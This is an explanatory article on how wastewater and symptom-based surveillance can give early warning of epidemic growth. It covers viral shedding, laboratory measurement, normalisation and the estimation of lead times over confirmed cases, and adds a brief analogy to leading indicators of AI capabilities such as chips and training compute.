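# Wastewater and symptom-based surveillance as early signals of epidemic growth, and possible counterparts for AI

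## What is a leading indicator of an epidemic, and what are a few days of warning worth?

Wastewater surveillance measures genetic traces of pathogens in sewage to follow infection in the population that a sewer system serves. Syndromic surveillance follows symptoms and care-seeking through data such as emergency department visits, helpline calls, medicine sales and web searches. *Implementing Syndromic Surveillance* (Mandl, Overhage and colleagues, 2004) defines it as relying on indicators that are "discernible before confirmed diagnoses are made". Health agencies use both methods partly in the hope of seeing an epidemic grow before the growth appears in confirmed cases, which are infections established by a laboratory or bedside test and reported to the health authorities.

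A leading indicator is a measurement that changes direction before the one people normally rely on. The term comes from economics and business, and epidemiologists use it loosely. Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), in *Making Waves*, searched the biomedical database PubMed for it alongside terms such as "public health" and "COVID-19" and found only 38 publications, many of which used "leading" to mean "most important".

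Lead time is the number of days by which one series runs ahead of another. It means little unless you know what the other series is and which date it is counted by. For example, if test results take three days to enter the public count, a sewage curve that runs two days ahead of cases by specimen date (the day the patient gave the sample) runs five days ahead of the same cases by reporting date (the day the result entered the count).

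### Growth and doubling time

A few days of warning can matter because infections multiply. When a new pathogen arrives, almost everyone is susceptible, and each infected person infects R₀ others on average (the basic reproduction number). After k rounds of transmission, one infection has become R₀ᵏ. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mechanics of Pandemics* how much an outbreak grows when the response is late. An intervention that comes three rounds late meets an outbreak eight times larger if R₀ is 2, and 27 times larger if R₀ is 3.

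R₀ alone does not determine how fast an epidemic grows, because a round of infection can take more or less time. The speed depends on the growth rate r, the proportional increase per day. The number of infected people after t days is I(t) = I₀·e^(rt), where I₀ is the number at the start. In the simplest standard model, r equals γ(R₀ − 1), where 1/γ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The doubling time T is 0.69/r, where 0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2. If the infectious period is half as long and R₀ is the same, the number of infected people doubles in half the time.

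This distinction mattered in practice early in 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, cite an early estimate of R₀ = 2.2 paired with a doubling time of 7.4 days. Under other assumptions about when people are infectious, the same R₀ fits an epidemic growing more than twice as fast. From European case counts before physical distancing took hold, they estimated a doubling time of about 3 days, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 across countries. The consensus among the British government's scientific advisers at the time was 5 to 6 days. The shorter figure looks reliable, because Italian hospital and intensive care numbers grew at a similar pace to Italian cases, and a constant rate of under-reporting lowers case counts without changing how fast they grow.

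The equation holds only while nearly everyone is still susceptible and people have not yet changed their behaviour. It also does not reliably describe the first few infections, which may die out by chance.

### From infection to hospital

Confirmed cases record this growth late, because a long chain of events separates an infection from its appearance in a count.

As a virus multiplies in the body, many infected people begin shedding it, releasing virus or its genetic material in stool and other fluids. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, Olesen and colleagues put the start of shedding in stool at 1 to 6 days before symptoms. Once shedding starts, sewage testing can detect the infection, even if the person never feels ill or sees a doctor.

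Symptoms come next, on average about 5 days after infection in Pellis and colleagues' estimate. Some people then search the web, buy medicine, stay home from work, ring a helpline or go to an emergency department. Syndromic surveillance collects the records that these actions can leave. It depends on people feeling ill and acting on it, so it starts later than sewage surveillance can and misses infections without symptoms.

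A doctor orders a test only after that, then a laboratory runs it and an official adds the result to the count. Hospital admission came about 5 days after the first symptoms in the British data that Pellis and colleagues analysed, compared with 4.4 days in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore. The order of the last steps can vary. From 13 March 2020, the UK told people with symptoms to isolate at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care, so a confirmed case there was in effect a hospital admission.

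The incubation period plus the time from first symptoms to hospital came to at least 9 days in every place compared except Singapore. If infections double every 3 days, they grow eightfold in 9 days, before new infections show up in the count. The effect of any countermeasure takes as long to appear. After Britain advised self-isolation on 13 March, its confirmed cases kept growing at 0.24 per day, a doubling time of just under 3 days, for another 9 days.

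A signal that appears early in the body or the pharmacy can lose its whole advantage to delays in reporting and analysis. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues measure timeliness from exposure to the start of a public health intervention, with milestones in between. A shop's till may record a sale at once, while a clinic may create its record hours after the visit. Some data providers send files only weekly. Software then has to sort the records and raise an alert, and an epidemiologist has to decide whether to investigate it.

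### What earlier action is worth

If the number of infected people doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in L days, so people who act L days earlier face an epidemic smaller by that factor.

Acting L days earlier on an epidemic that doubles every T days reduces its size by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of 3 days, acting 6 days earlier gives a factor of 2², or 4. With a doubling time of 7 days, acting 4 days earlier gives 2^(4/7), or about 1.5. The exponent L/T is the lead measured in doublings, which is 2 in the first case and roughly 0.6 in the second. Measuring the lead in doublings rather than days makes fast and slow processes comparable.

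The L in the formula is how many days sooner somebody acts. This usable lead is what remains after sampling, laboratory work, reporting and the wait to be sure that the rise is real. Suppose a sewage curve runs six days ahead of cases. If transport and laboratory work take two days and officials wait two more for a confirming sample, two days remain. At a doubling time of three days, the benefit falls from a factor of 4 to about 1.6.

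The first wave in England allows two comparisons between this simple formula and fuller models. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulated earlier voluntary distancing and lockdown. Confirmed cases by 1 June 2020 would have been 74% lower if both had come one week earlier, and 93% lower if both had come two weeks earlier. These results fit the formula closely, since both imply a doubling time of about 3.6 days. The agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the simulation shifted the same measures along a growing case curve, which is more or less what the formula does.

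*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* gives a smaller effect. In that model, a national lockdown one week earlier lowers first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, with a credible range of 15,900 to 38,400, and a lockdown one week later raises them to 132,800. The earlier date cuts deaths by a factor of 1.9, where a 3-day doubling time would predict a factor of 5. A likely reason is that the government had introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, a week before the lockdown, so the epidemic had probably slowed before the lockdown began. The formula needs the doubling time at the moment of action, which may be much longer than in the unchecked epidemic. In its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling that puts the difference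 at about 23,000 deaths in England.

A day of warning is worth less in a slower epidemic. *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* estimates that intervening four weeks earlier in Sierra Leone would have halved both the costs and the health losses. In the second English model, intervening one week earlier had about as much effect.

Contreras and colleagues show that early action stops an epidemic from growing only if it cuts transmission by at least 1 − 1/R₀, which is half for R₀ = 2 and two thirds for R₀ = 3. Weaker action only slows the growth. An earlier lockdown also leaves more people susceptible, so the model of English deaths allows for a larger second wave unless the autumn measures come earlier too.

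Fresher data can still help a government that adjusts its restrictions as it goes. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated one policy based on hospital tests that were 14 days old and another based on rapid public tests that were 2 days old. The fresher data cut cumulative cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. However, the model assumes a policymaker who responds to every reading, which real governments do not do.

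### Three uses of sewage data, and why no single lead time exists

Olesen and colleagues argue that sewage data have no single lead time of the kind assumed above, because people use the data for three different purposes and "leading" means something different for each.

One use of sewage testing is to give early warning that someone is infected in a college dormitory, a nursing home or a town with almost no COVID-19. The lead time is the gap between the first detection in sewage and the first detection by other means, so it depends heavily on what those other means are. If everyone in the building takes a test every day, testing sewage adds almost no warning. If nobody looks for infections until people fall ill, the lead is at least the 1 to 6 days between shedding and symptoms, and slow results from patients' tests lengthen it.

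Wastewater data can also provide an independent estimate of prevalence, the number of people infected at a given time, which is useful mostly as a check on case counts. If sewage readings rise while case counts stay flat, testing is probably missing infections. Rising case counts with flat sewage readings may mean that the health service is testing more people. Olesen and colleagues compare this with influenza monitoring. Doctors' visits for flu-like illness could in principle rise before hospital admissions, but health officials value them mainly as another measure of the same flu season. Olesen and colleagues suspect that a few days' notice matters less than independent confirmation that an epidemic is growing or has peaked.

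The hardest task is alerting people to bursts of new infections during an epidemic, such as those after Thanksgiving or the Super Bowl. As of 2021, there appeared to be only anecdotal attempts to do this. Such alerts are also difficult to check, because case counts dip at weekends and are irregular around holidays, while a seven-day average smooths away the burst.

Most published lead times come from using wastewater to track prevalence. Researchers shift the case curve against the sewage curve and report the shift at which the two correlate best, often somewhere between 2 and 8 days. Olesen and colleagues give several reasons not to treat this number as a property of sewage. People who shed virus today will become cases at different times, and some never will, so the case curve is blurred as well as delayed relative to the sewage curve. The delay also changes with who is catching the virus,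 the variant, the supply of tests and the statistical method. The correlation also tends to have a flat peak. In their Boston data, many shifts fit nearly as well as the best one, and a health department might sensibly prefer a slightly worse fit that gives it more notice.

All three worked for Biobot Analytics, a company that tests sewage, and had a commercial interest in the method. But they play down the method's most marketable feature, and the dependence on testing follows from the chain of delays regardless of who points it out.

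### When is an alarm right?

Lead time also doesn't show how often a signal is wrong, but three standard measures do. An invented example illustrates how they differ. Suppose a sewage programme monitors 20 towns for 50 weeks, or 1,000 town-weeks, and infections begin to rise in 50 of those town-weeks.

| | Real rise | No real rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
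| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real rises that set off an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of quiet weeks without an alarm, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that precede or coincide with a real rise, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. More than two-thirds of the alarms are therefore false, even though the detector's sensitivity and specificity seem good.

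Most alarms in this example are false because real rises are rare. If infections were rising in 500 of the 1,000 town-weeks, the same detector would give 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 89%. An alarm is therefore more likely to be correct in a bad winter than in a quiet summer, even if the laboratory's methods stay the same.

Waiting for another sample can make an alarm more reliable, but the epidemic keeps growing in the meantime, by about 26% a day if it doubles every 3 days. Acting on every alarm also has drawbacks. Buehler and colleagues warn of the substantial cost of investigating false alarms, and Contreras and colleagues add that repeated false alarms can erode public trust. How much reliability to give up for speed depends on how burdensome the response is, so a second round of sampling requires less certainty than closing schools.

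Artificial intelligence may have leading indicators too. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working software, and developers and outside testers usually measure it only once the system exists. An AI input is something AI development consumes, such as chips, data centers, electricity or money. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Companies must buy chips and build data centers before they can train models on them, so some inputs could change well before capabilities do. As with sewage, their value as a warning would depend on how much of that lead is usable, how fast capabilities double and how often the alarm is false.

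## How does an infection become a number in a sewage sample?

A sewage laboratory reports how many copies of a short stretch of a virus's genetic material it found in a litre of sewage or a gram of sewage solids. To estimate the number of infections from that figure, you need to know how much virus an infected person sheds into the sewer and what happens to it before the laboratory measures it. Both are hard to determine, even for SARS-CoV-2, which most of this research concerns.

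### Who sheds, when and how much

SARS-CoV-2 reaches the sewer mainly in stool. Most studies that looked for it in urine found none, so *Predicting the dispersal of SARS-CoV-2 RNA from the wastewater treatment plant* leaves urine out of its model. In *Frequency, dynamics, and duration of faecal shedding in SARS-CoV-2-infected individuals*, Abunijela, Greiner and colleagues (2026) pooled 32 studies with 1,847 patients, 54% of whom had detectable viral RNA (the virus's genetic material) in their stool. The share in individual studies ranged from 18% to 100%. Smaller studies tended to report higher shares, perhaps because researchers who found little virus published less often. Most of the studies took place in hospitals or clinics in 2020 and 2021, with mainly unvaccinated patients.

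Researchers probably missed some people who were shedding the virus in their stool because they sampled too seldom. Arts, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal and quantitative fecal shedding dynamics of SARS-CoV-2, pepper mild mottle virus*, followed 48 infected people in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected a median of nine stool samples from each. Twenty-four of the 31 people who gave at least three samples over 15 days or more tested positive at least once.

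There is little direct evidence that shedding starts before symptoms. Arts and colleagues had only four samples from before symptoms began, and two were positive. The three studies that measured the amount of virus in stool well found that it peaked 3, 7 and 9 days after the first symptoms, and levels in stool typically lagged those in the nose and throat by 3 to 10 days. Abunijela and colleagues suggest that the virus needs this time to pass into the gut and perhaps infect cells there. Most of the virus from an infection therefore probably reaches the sewer after the patient falls ill.

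Estimates of how long shedding lasts disagree. In the pooled data, half of the people who shed virus were still doing so 22 days after their symptoms began. Patients in two newer studies stopped sooner. Hink, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *SARS-CoV-2 Fecal Shedding Dynamics Among People with Symptomatic COVID-19*, enrolled people in St. Louis between March 2023 and April 2024, 96% of them vaccinated. They found viral RNA in 88% of the first stool samples and 40% of those taken a week later, and only occasionally after that. Kellingray, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 shedding in feces and saliva*, report a steeper fall in Norfolk, England, in the winter of 2021–22. Only 13% of samples were positive in the second week after diagnosis, and none were positive from the fifth week on.

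The newer figures are probably a better guide to a population in which most people have been exposed to the virus or vaccinated, but the evidence behind them is limited. Hink and colleagues' results come from a conference abstract with 25 complete sets of samples, and Kellingray and colleagues had only four sets from the first week.

How much virus each person sheds is even less certain. In Arts and colleagues' group, individual peaks ranged from 34 copies to 2.8 million copies per milligram of dry stool and occurred anywhere from day 2 to day 27 after symptoms began. A few people were still shedding more than 100,000 copies per milligram after day 25. In *Estimated transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants from wastewater are unbiased and robust*, Dreifuss, Huisman and colleagues (2025) assume that late shedding normally halves every one to two days. Both can be right if late heavy shedders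 are rare, but groups of a few dozen patients are too small to show how rare they are.

The simulations in *The signal is not flushed away* (2025) use measurements from 2020 to set the standard deviation of viral shedding between people at 1.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At that spread, someone one standard deviation above the typical person sheds 12 times as much virus. If shedding follows a bell curve on that scale, the heaviest 5% of shedders contribute about 80% of the virus in the sewer.

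### Adding up everyone's shedding

The standard model adds together what everyone infected over the past few weeks sheds today. Let I(t) be the number of new infections on day t, w(s) the average number of copies a person sheds s days after infection, and F(t) the volume of sewage on day t. The concentration is

C(t) = [I(t)·w(0) + I(t−1)·w(1) + I(t−2)·w(2) + …] / F(t)

The average w(s) includes infected people who shed nothing. The sum is a convolution. *Semiparametric inference of effective reproduction number dynamics from wastewater pathogen surveillance data* (2023) describes a method by Huisman and colleagues that inverts it to estimate infections from concentrations.

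An invented example shows the effect of the shape of w(s). A sewer carries 10 million litres a day, and each infection releases 10 billion copies in total. Ten people a day catch the virus before day 0, 100 a day from day 0 to day 9, and 10 a day from day 10 on. With a short shedding curve, each person releases half of the total on the third day after infection and half on the fourth. With a long curve, each person releases a tenth every day from the third to the twelfth.

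| Day | New infections that day | Copies per litre, short curve | Copies per litre, long curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| 7 | 100 | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| 12 | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 14 | 10 | 10,000 | 82,000 |
| 17 | 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| 22 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On day 4 with the long curve, the 200 people infected on days 0 and 1 and the 80 infected over the eight days before day 0 each shed a billion copies. Together they release 280 billion copies into 10 million litres, or 28,000 per litre.

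The short curve reproduces the ten-day burst about three and a half days late. The long curve turns the sudden jump into a slow climb, and the reading peaks two days after infections drop. Four days after the drop, it is still at 82% of its peak. The readings on days 7 and 17 are identical, although ten times as many people caught the virus on day 7. With a long curve, a single reading mixes new infections with old ones, so you need to know whether readings are rising or falling to interpret it.

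Dreifuss and colleagues approximate the sewage load as the infection curve multiplied by the total amount each person sheds and delayed by the average time from infection to shedding. That average is 3.5 days for the short shedding curve and 7.5 days for the long one.

The approximation overstates the delay while an epidemic is growing fast, because recent infections then outnumber older ones. If infections double every three days, the short curve delays the signal by 3.5 days and the long curve by 6.6. Once growth is steady, the signal also doubles every three days, whatever the shape of the curve. But the long curve's signal is about half as high as the short curve's at any moment, so it crosses a given alarm level about three days later.

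Real curves are smoother than these two. *Modeling Disease Transmission Dynamics with Population-Weighted Spatial Inference for Wastewater-Based Epidemiology* (2026) uses a curve with a mean of 4.5 days and a standard deviation of 2 days for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in infants. The evidence for SARS-CoV-2 is consistent with anything from a similarly short curve to one with a tail of several weeks.

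Some researchers estimate the number of infected people. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* (2024) describes the usual formula, which multiplies the concentration of virus in the sewage by the flow, then divides by the product of the stool each person produces and the viral copies in each gram of stool. If the true shedding rate is twice the assumed one, the estimate will be double the true number. Because the shedding rate is poorly known, sewage is a much better guide to whether infections are rising than to how many there are.

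### From the sewer to the laboratory

SARS-CoV-2 soon stops being infectious in sewage, but its RNA lasts longer. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* describes the RNA as relatively stable and detectable for several days. How much RNA is lost depends on the temperature and on how long the sewage spends in the pipes. Losing a constant fraction lowers every reading by the same proportion and leaves the trend intact. But if warm weather speeds up the decay, readings can fall while infections hold steady.

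Virus arrives at a treatment plant in pulses, since people flush at different times of day. A grab sample, a bottle filled at one moment, can catch a pulse or miss it. Many plants therefore use an automatic sampler that draws small amounts over 24 hours and mixes them into a composite. The six Swiss plants in Dreifuss and colleagues' study collected a composite every day, drawing more when more sewage was flowing. They kept the samples at 4 °C for up to five days before sending them to a central laboratory. Any such delay shortens the warning time by the same amount.

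The evidence that grab samples are less reliable than composite samples is weaker than it appears. *Data Analysis and Modeling for Transitioning Between Laboratory Methods for Detecting SARS-CoV-2* (Warns, Mrowiec and colleagues, 2025) compares two laboratory methods on about 300 samples from the Chicago area. Only one method detected the virus in 42 of the samples, 35 of which were grab samples. But 13 of the 17 sampling sites supplied grab samples, so grab samples would make up most of the mismatches even if they were as reliable as composites.

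The laboratory then chooses which part of the sewage to test. SARS-CoV-2 has a fatty envelope and tends to stick to solid particles, where its RNA can be orders of magnitude more concentrated than in the liquid. Laboratories traditionally removed the solids and tested the liquid, but some now test the solids that settle out. *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater* (Schenk, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) used data from 189 American plants whose samples all went to one laboratory. That laboratory spins the solids in a centrifuge for 30 minutes to remove water and reports RNA copies per gram of dry material instead of per litre.

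Laboratories that test liquid usually concentrate the virus first, using filters or magnetic beads that bind to it. They then break the virus particles open and isolate the RNA, a step called extraction. A clean-up step removes substances in sewage that would interfere with the measurement. The Swiss laboratory reduced 40 millilitres of sewage to 80 microlitres of extract, a 500th of the volume.

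Much of the virus can be lost before it is measured. To estimate the loss, laboratories add a known quantity of a similar virus, often one that infects cattle, and measure how much they recover. Rogers (2025) found in *Variability and Uncertainty in SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater-Based Surveillance Normalization* that some laboratories accepted recoveries as low as 0.1%. Recovery can also differ between two stand-in viruses in the same sample, so using it to correct the SARS-CoV-2 figure may add error.

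Laboratories measure the amount of RNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). An enzyme first converts the RNA into DNA, and PCR then roughly doubles a chosen stretch of that DNA in every cycle of heating and cooling. In quantitative PCR (RT-qPCR), a probe glows more brightly as copies accumulate, and the machine records the cycle at which the glow crosses a threshold. A sample with half as much starting material takes one more cycle to reach the threshold. The laboratory converts the recorded cycle into a number of copies by comparing it with results from samples of known concentration.

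Digital PCR avoids that comparison by dividing the extract among thousands of tiny compartments, running the reaction in each and counting how many light up. If a share p of the compartments lights up, the average number of copies per compartment is −ln(1−p), which accounts for compartments that started with more than one copy.

Every method has a detection limit, the lowest concentration of virus it can reliably detect. In Chicago, the old method (filters and RT-qPCR) had a limit of 67 copies per litre. The new one (magnetic beads and digital PCR) had a limit of 4,080, although it let the laboratory handle almost 200 samples a week instead of 30. In the invented sewer above, 67 copies per litre corresponds to about one new infection every two weeks, and 4,080 to about four a day. A programme set up to catch the first few infections in a town could therefore get a warning with the old method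 and none with the new one.

### Does normalisation help?

Normalisation means dividing the virus reading by a marker of how much human waste the sample contains, so that dilution cancels out. The simplest alternative is to multiply the virus concentration by the day's flow to get the total number of virus copies passing through the plant. According to Rogers, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prefers to correct for flow and population in its own reporting when it has both figures.

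The concentration has to be multiplied by the flow on the day of sampling. *Inferring Transmission Dynamics of Respiratory Syncytial Virus from Houston Wastewater* (2025) multiplies weekly concentrations by the plant's median flow, which converts the units but doesn't correct for dilution in a wet week.

The most popular marker in recent studies is pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus that people swallow with peppers and pepper products and pass in their stool. Arts and colleagues found it in all 48 of their participants and in 96% of the samples. Rainwater dilutes both this virus and SARS-CoV-2, so the ratio of the two should stay the same.

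However, the marker also varies for reasons other than dilution, such as diet. On a logarithmic scale, the raw reading is the true signal plus errors from dilution and measurement. Dividing by the marker removes the dilution error but adds the marker's other variation. If the two are independent, normalisation reduces the total error only when dilution varies more than the marker does for other reasons.

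Arts and colleagues found that levels of the pepper virus marker changed more than 1,000-fold between samples from the same person in 44 of 45 people. *Temporal landscape of human gut RNA and DNA virome in SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports lower levels in hospitalised COVID-19 patients than in people without the disease, and the difference persisted after recovery.

Rogers reviewed the correction methods in use and concluded that the most common ones vary by orders of magnitude more than what they are meant to correct. If so, they add uncertainty. There is no agreed way to test this, because researchers usually judge a method by how well its results match case counts, which have become much less complete.

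Schenk and colleagues reached the same conclusions with and without the pepper virus correction. They compared averages over whole states, where the diets of millions of people even out and local storms matter less. In a small town with little rain entering its sewers, there is less dilution to correct for and fewer people to even out differences in diet, so normalisation is more likely to do harm. It looks most useful in a large city whose sewers also carry storm water.

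A steadier marker would help. *Longitudinal fecal shedding of SARS-CoV-2, pepper mild mottle virus* (Liu, Sablon and colleagues, 2024) suggests DNA from human mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells. This DNA appeared in all 155 stool samples from 42 patients. Its highest level was about 4,700 times its lowest, while the highest level of pepper mild mottle virus was more than 4 million times its lowest.

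### Why a reading can change when infections haven't

Rain and melting snow get into sewers through street drains and leaky pipes. If a storm doubles the flow in the invented sewer, a reading of 100,000 copies per litre falls to 50,000. In an epidemic that doubles every three days, that cancels out three days of growth in the reading. The reading jumps when the flow returns to normal, and an observer who ignored the rain could mistake the jump for a surge in infections.

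Visitors during a festival or holiday season also add stool and virus to the sewage, so dividing by the number of residents overstates how common the virus is among residents. The pepper virus ratio corrects for the extra stool, but it doesn't show whether the infected people are residents or visitors.

One person can greatly raise the reading in a small catchment. The most concentrated sample in Arts and colleagues' study held 2.8 million copies per milligram. At 29 grams of dry stool a day, the figure that Abunijela and colleagues use, this comes to 81 billion copies a day, about what 530 people would shed at the typical level for a positive sample. That person would add 81,000 copies to each litre in a town with a flow of 1 million litres a day, but only 81 at a city plant treating 1 billion litres a day. Consistent with this, Schenk and colleagues found that readings varied more at smaller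 plants.

A change of laboratory method can create a false trend. The CDC advises recording a sample with no detectable virus as half the detection limit. In Chicago, that value was 33.5 copies per litre under the old method and 2,040 under the new one, a 60-fold jump with no change in the sewage. In the relationship that Warns and colleagues fitted between the methods, a doubling by the new method corresponded to a 3.4-fold rise by the old one, so switching could alter the apparent speed of an epidemic as well as its level. They recommend running both methods side by side until the fitted relationship settles, which took about 50 samples with detectable virus in their data.

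The amount of virus that infected people shed can also change with the variant. As Omicron BA.1 replaced Delta in Switzerland in the winter of 2021–22, Dreifuss and colleagues saw the number of viral copies in sewage per confirmed case fall by 47%. The share of tests coming back positive rose over the same weeks, which suggests that testing was missing more infections. Missing more infections should have raised the number of copies per confirmed case, so the real drop in shedding may have been larger. By contrast, one study in Abunijela and colleagues' review found significantly more virus in stool from people infected with the later variants BA.2.86 or JN.1 than with earlier variants.

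Immunity from vaccination or earlier infection might also reduce shedding, but the evidence conflicts. In Kellingray and colleagues' study, the odds of a positive sample (stool or saliva) were 78% lower for vaccinated people, but the study included very few unvaccinated people. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference, with 54% of vaccinated and 57% of unvaccinated patients shedding virus in stool.

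If people shed less of a new variant, this causes only limited errors in the growth estimates used for early warning. In Dreifuss and colleagues' simulation, people infected with a new variant shed half as much virus as those infected with the old one. Sewage data showed total infections starting to grow two days later than they really did, and the error in estimated growth disappeared once the new variant had taken over. The estimated number of infections, however, stays too low until someone recalibrates it, and will need recalibrating again if shedding keeps changing.

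## How many days ahead of confirmed cases does sewage run?

In the spring of 2020, Peccia, Zulli and colleagues at Yale University measured SARS-CoV-2 RNA in the sewage of New Haven, Connecticut, every day during the city's first wave of COVID-19. They sampled primary sludge, the solids that settle out when sewage enters a treatment plant. The plant served about 200,000 people in New Haven and three neighbouring towns. Their paper, *SARS-CoV-2 RNA concentrations in primary municipal sewage sludge as a leading indicator* (2020), reported that the sludge signal ran seven days ahead of confirmed cases and three days ahead of hospital admissions.

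That was a preprint with data up to 1 May. The published study extended the data to 1 June and dated cases in two ways. The published figures below come from Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Tracks Community Infection Dynamics*.

| Sludge compared with | Lead in the preprint | Lead in the published study |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests by specimen date | not given | 0–2 days |
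| Hospital admissions | 3 days | 1–4 days |
| Positive tests by reporting date | 7 days | 6–8 days |

The sludge signal ran a week ahead of positive tests when they were dated by when results were reported, but barely ahead when the same tests were dated by when they were taken. The difference of about six days is roughly how long a positive result took to enter the count, so most of the week's lead in the preprint came from slow test reporting. The reviewers at Johns Hopkins warn that such leads are unlikely to hold where tests are rapid or where people without symptoms are tested regularly.

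An official in April 2020 could see cases by reporting date, because nobody can draw the specimen-date curve until the results arrive. Cases by specimen date show how much of sewage's lead would remain if test results were instant.

The sludge figures also overstate the usable lead, because Peccia and colleagues dated each reading by the morning they took the sample, but froze the samples and analysed them later. A routine programme can work much faster. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* describes eight treatment plants in northern California where staff sampled daily and posted results on a website within 24 hours. At that speed, New Haven would have kept five to seven days of its lead over reported cases.

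### A model of the New Haven outbreak

Sewage ran less far ahead of hospital admissions than many people had expected. Kaplan, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to explain the short lead by modelling the same outbreak in *Aligning SARS-CoV-2 Indicators via an Epidemic Model*. The two teams overlapped, so this isn't an independent check.

The model simulates the number of new infections each day, then calculates each indicator from these counts with the same kind of weighted sum as the standard shedding model. Each indicator therefore roughly follows infections after its average delay. For hospital admissions, the weights are the probabilities of each delay between infection and admission. The researchers then scale each curve to match the observed numbers.

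One estimate uses an average delay of 13.5 days from infection to hospital admission, taken from published studies of patients. For sludge, it assumes that people shed virus in proportion to how infectious they are, so the delay follows the generation time, the interval between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Data from Wuhan gave an average generation time of 8.9 days, so sludge should lead admissions by 13.5 − 8.9 = 4.6 days.

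Both series fit the model reasonably well, although the sludge readings peaked higher than predicted. The fit gave an R₀ of 2.34, in line with estimates from other places. But the predicted lead of 4.6 days comes from two delays measured elsewhere, and the New Haven data could only support or contradict them. The assumption about shedding is the weaker part. Other groups published generation times 3 to 4 days shorter, and using those would lengthen the predicted lead to about 8 days, far above the 1 to 4 days in the published study. This is probably because virus appears in stool later than a person's infectiousness would suggest, which agrees with the finding that levels in stool peak days after levels in the nose and throat. *Scaling SARS-CoV-2 wastewater concentrations to population estimates of infection*, a later model of New Haven, still relies on the same assumption.

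The model's delays also imply that sewage's lead is shorter when the epidemic is growing faster, which is when early warning is most useful. Fast growth shortens the effective delays, as it does with a long shedding curve, and it shortens the delay for admissions more because admission delays vary more. With a doubling time of three days, the effective delay is about 7.4 days for sludge and 10.5 days for admissions, so the lead shrinks to about 3 days. If infections halve every two weeks, the lead grows to about 5 days.

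### How researchers measure a lead

Most studies use cross-correlation, which shifts the sewage and case curves relative to each other until they correlate best. Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, whatever their units. In New Haven, sewage correlated best with cases at a shift of seven days (0.994) and with hospital admissions at a shift of three days (0.996).

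Peccia and colleagues smoothed the curves before calculating those correlations, and any two smooth curves with a single hump match closely once you line them up. A near-perfect correlation at the best shift therefore doesn't show how precise the estimated shift is. To judge that, you need to know how much lower the correlation is at neighbouring shifts.

Smoothing can also create a lead. A seven-day average that ends today is centered on three days ago. If researchers smooth the case counts this way but not the sewage readings, sewage's apparent lead grows by about three days.

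A simpler method is to compare peak dates. The New Haven sludge signal peaked on 9 April, admissions on 12 April and reported cases on 16 April, which gives the same leads of three and seven days. This method depends on one day from each curve, so a few odd readings near the peak can change the result. It also measures the lead at the peak, while officials most want notice of the start of a wave. Prolonged viral shedding can also delay the peak in sewage without delaying the start of its rise.

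The third method, threshold crossing, compares the days on which the two series first pass preset levels. It is the most like a real alarm, but the lead it measures depends on where researchers set the levels. During steady growth, they can get almost any lead by moving them.

### Why steady growth hides the lead

Suppose that sewage readings grow exponentially, so that W(t) = A·e^(rt), where A is the reading at the start and r is the growth rate. Suppose also that cases follow L days later, with b cases for each unit of the sewage signal. Then

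C(t) = b·W(t − L) = b·A·e^(r(t − L)) = e^(−rL)·b·W(t)

While infections grow exponentially at rate r, delaying the case curve by L days is the same as multiplying it by e^(−rL). If infections double every three days, a six-day delay cuts the curve to a quarter of its height. From the growth phase alone, an observer can't tell whether cases trail sewage by six days or have no delay and testing finds a quarter as many infections, because nobody knows in advance what fraction testing finds.

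Cross-correlation fails here for the same reason. Sliding an exponential curve in time multiplies every value by the same number, which doesn't affect correlation, so every shift gives a correlation of exactly 1.

Threshold crossing gives a lead time that depends partly on an arbitrary choice of alarm level. If the alarm level for cases is 20 a day instead of 10, the case alarm comes one doubling time later, and the measured lead of sewage grows by that amount. Two teams studying the same epidemic could choose different levels and report leads that differ by three days.

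The delay is visible only when growth changes, because a bend or peak then appears in one series before the other. New Haven had one main peak, so its estimates rest largely on the weeks around it. After shifting cases by seven days, Peccia and colleagues found 1,305 RNA copies per millilitre for each new reported case before the peak and 1,240 after it. A wrong shift would make these two numbers differ. If an epidemic doubled every four days on the way up and halved every ten on the way down, a one-day error would produce a gap of about 27%. The observed gap is 5%, so a seven-day shift lines up the two curves well.

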